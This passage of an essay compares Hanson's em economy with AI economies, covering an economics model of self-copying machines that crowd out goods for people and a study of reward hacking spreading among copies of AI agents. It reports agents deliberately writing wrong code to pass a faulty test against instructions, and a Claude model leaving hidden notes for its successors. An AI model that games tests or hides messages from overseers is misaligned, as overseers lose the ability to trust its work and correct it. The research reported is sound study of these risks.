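Ems would remove much of this bottleneck. Copies of one experienced doctor could check diagnoses, and they would understand what patients want because they remember being human. A hospital would still need auditors copied from a different person, since the doctor's copies would all overlook the same things. If human judgment stays valuable in an economy of AI models, Hanson's scenario is a poor guide to what humans would earn there, because in his scenario judgment is as easy to copy as any other skill.

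### Machines that make more machines

Hanson thought that ems who copied themselves just to have more copies would run out of money, but *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy where machines with the same tendency take over. Hadfield and Koh present this outcome as a stark failure of the usual theorem that competitive markets are efficient.

Each firm in the model owns one machine and decides how much electricity to buy for it. The total supply of electricity is fixed. The machine's software turns the first h units of output into copies of the machine and the rest into goods for people. Machines wear out after one round of production, so the best value of h is one, which replaces the machine and leaves everything else for consumption.

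Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.01. They make slightly fewer goods and 1% more machines. If firms treat them like the others, a group that starts as one machine in a million will be as numerous as the ordinary machines after about 1,400 rounds.

The market can stop machines from making too many copies of themselves if buyers can read the software perfectly. Buyers pay little for a machine with this flaw, so it isn't worth much electricity to its owner, and it dies out. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the surplus copies sell at the ordinary price and the flaw spreads.

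In the intermediate case, buyers see a noisy signal of how many machines each machine has produced. Ely and Szentes prove the surprising result that even a very accurate signal is not nearly as good as a perfect one. An error that is ten times smaller has a tenth of the advantage in copying, but the market's ability to hold it back shrinks by much more, perhaps a hundredfold. Some error is therefore always small enough to get through, and another can then build on it. The only stable outcome is one where machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

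Hanson's ems own themselves, so an em that makes a useless copy bears the loss. In Ely and Szentes's economy, the loss falls on the firms that buy the surplus copies without knowing what they are buying. Self-ownership would therefore protect an em economy from this particular failure, but AI models don't own themselves.

The result is harsher than present conditions warrant because it assumes that machines load their own software onto whatever hardware they build, and that people can't rewrite that software. Today the owner of a chip decides which model runs on it and can delete that model later. The assumptions would fit better if AI systems one day train their successors with little human supervision. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests letting costs rise as machines multiply and allowing richer contracts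 between people and machines. Rising costs would help only if they slowed the growth of the rogue machines more than that of the others, since the result depends on relative growth. Contracts look more promising, because a seller who had to compensate buyers for a machine that made too many copies of itself would have a reason to inspect it before the sale.

### Do copies keep the same values?

Copies can also misbehave together without any change in their software. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six advanced models. The first 14 used only gpt-5.6-luna, so every agent was a copy with the same trained weights.

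Each agent got a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any special trick to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, each labeled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

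Cheating spread even when it was rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a single bad example doesn't always spread.

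These results complicate Shulman's claim that an organisation could test a saved mind and then trust its copies. A tester who examined gpt-5.6-luna alone would have put the rate of cheating at 7% and missed how it behaved in teams. The copies did behave alike, in that they were all easily influenced by others. Testing would therefore have to include the others the copies will work with, and nobody can try every combination.

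The evidence is more favorable for Shulman's other safeguard, ending copies and starting fresh ones. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no one else's work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly above the 32%. Other notes could still pass on something worse than these did. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for its successors.

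Warnings also helped, which supports Hanson's idea that clans would watch their own members. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 with two warnings. But after the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the record didn't show whether it had.

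The choice of which mind to copy also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Hanson and Shulman both expect employers to choose carefully whom they copy, and such a large difference between models suggests that this choice could matter more than any later supervision. However, these results cover only one kind of task and one kind of temptation, which is a narrow basis for trusting a model.

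It is harder to say whether any agent's values changed. Agents that saw an accepted cheat may simply have taken it to mean that cheating was allowed. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. In a small open model, Vaid also measured internal activity on a scale from 0, for an agent working alone, to 1, for an agent told that cheating was permitted. The reading was 0.49 for agents that saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 for agents that saw the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlap. Agents could also learn a working method from the cheat, which may be why many copied it even when the record showed that the system had rejected it.

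An em in the same situation would remember decades of following or breaking rules, know its teammates, and have a clan whose reputation it could ruin. That might make it steadier than a language model that has only its instructions and a few files to go on. But an em that keeps its memories from one task to the next might also keep its bad habits longer than Vaid's agents, which mostly lost their memories when the conversation ended.
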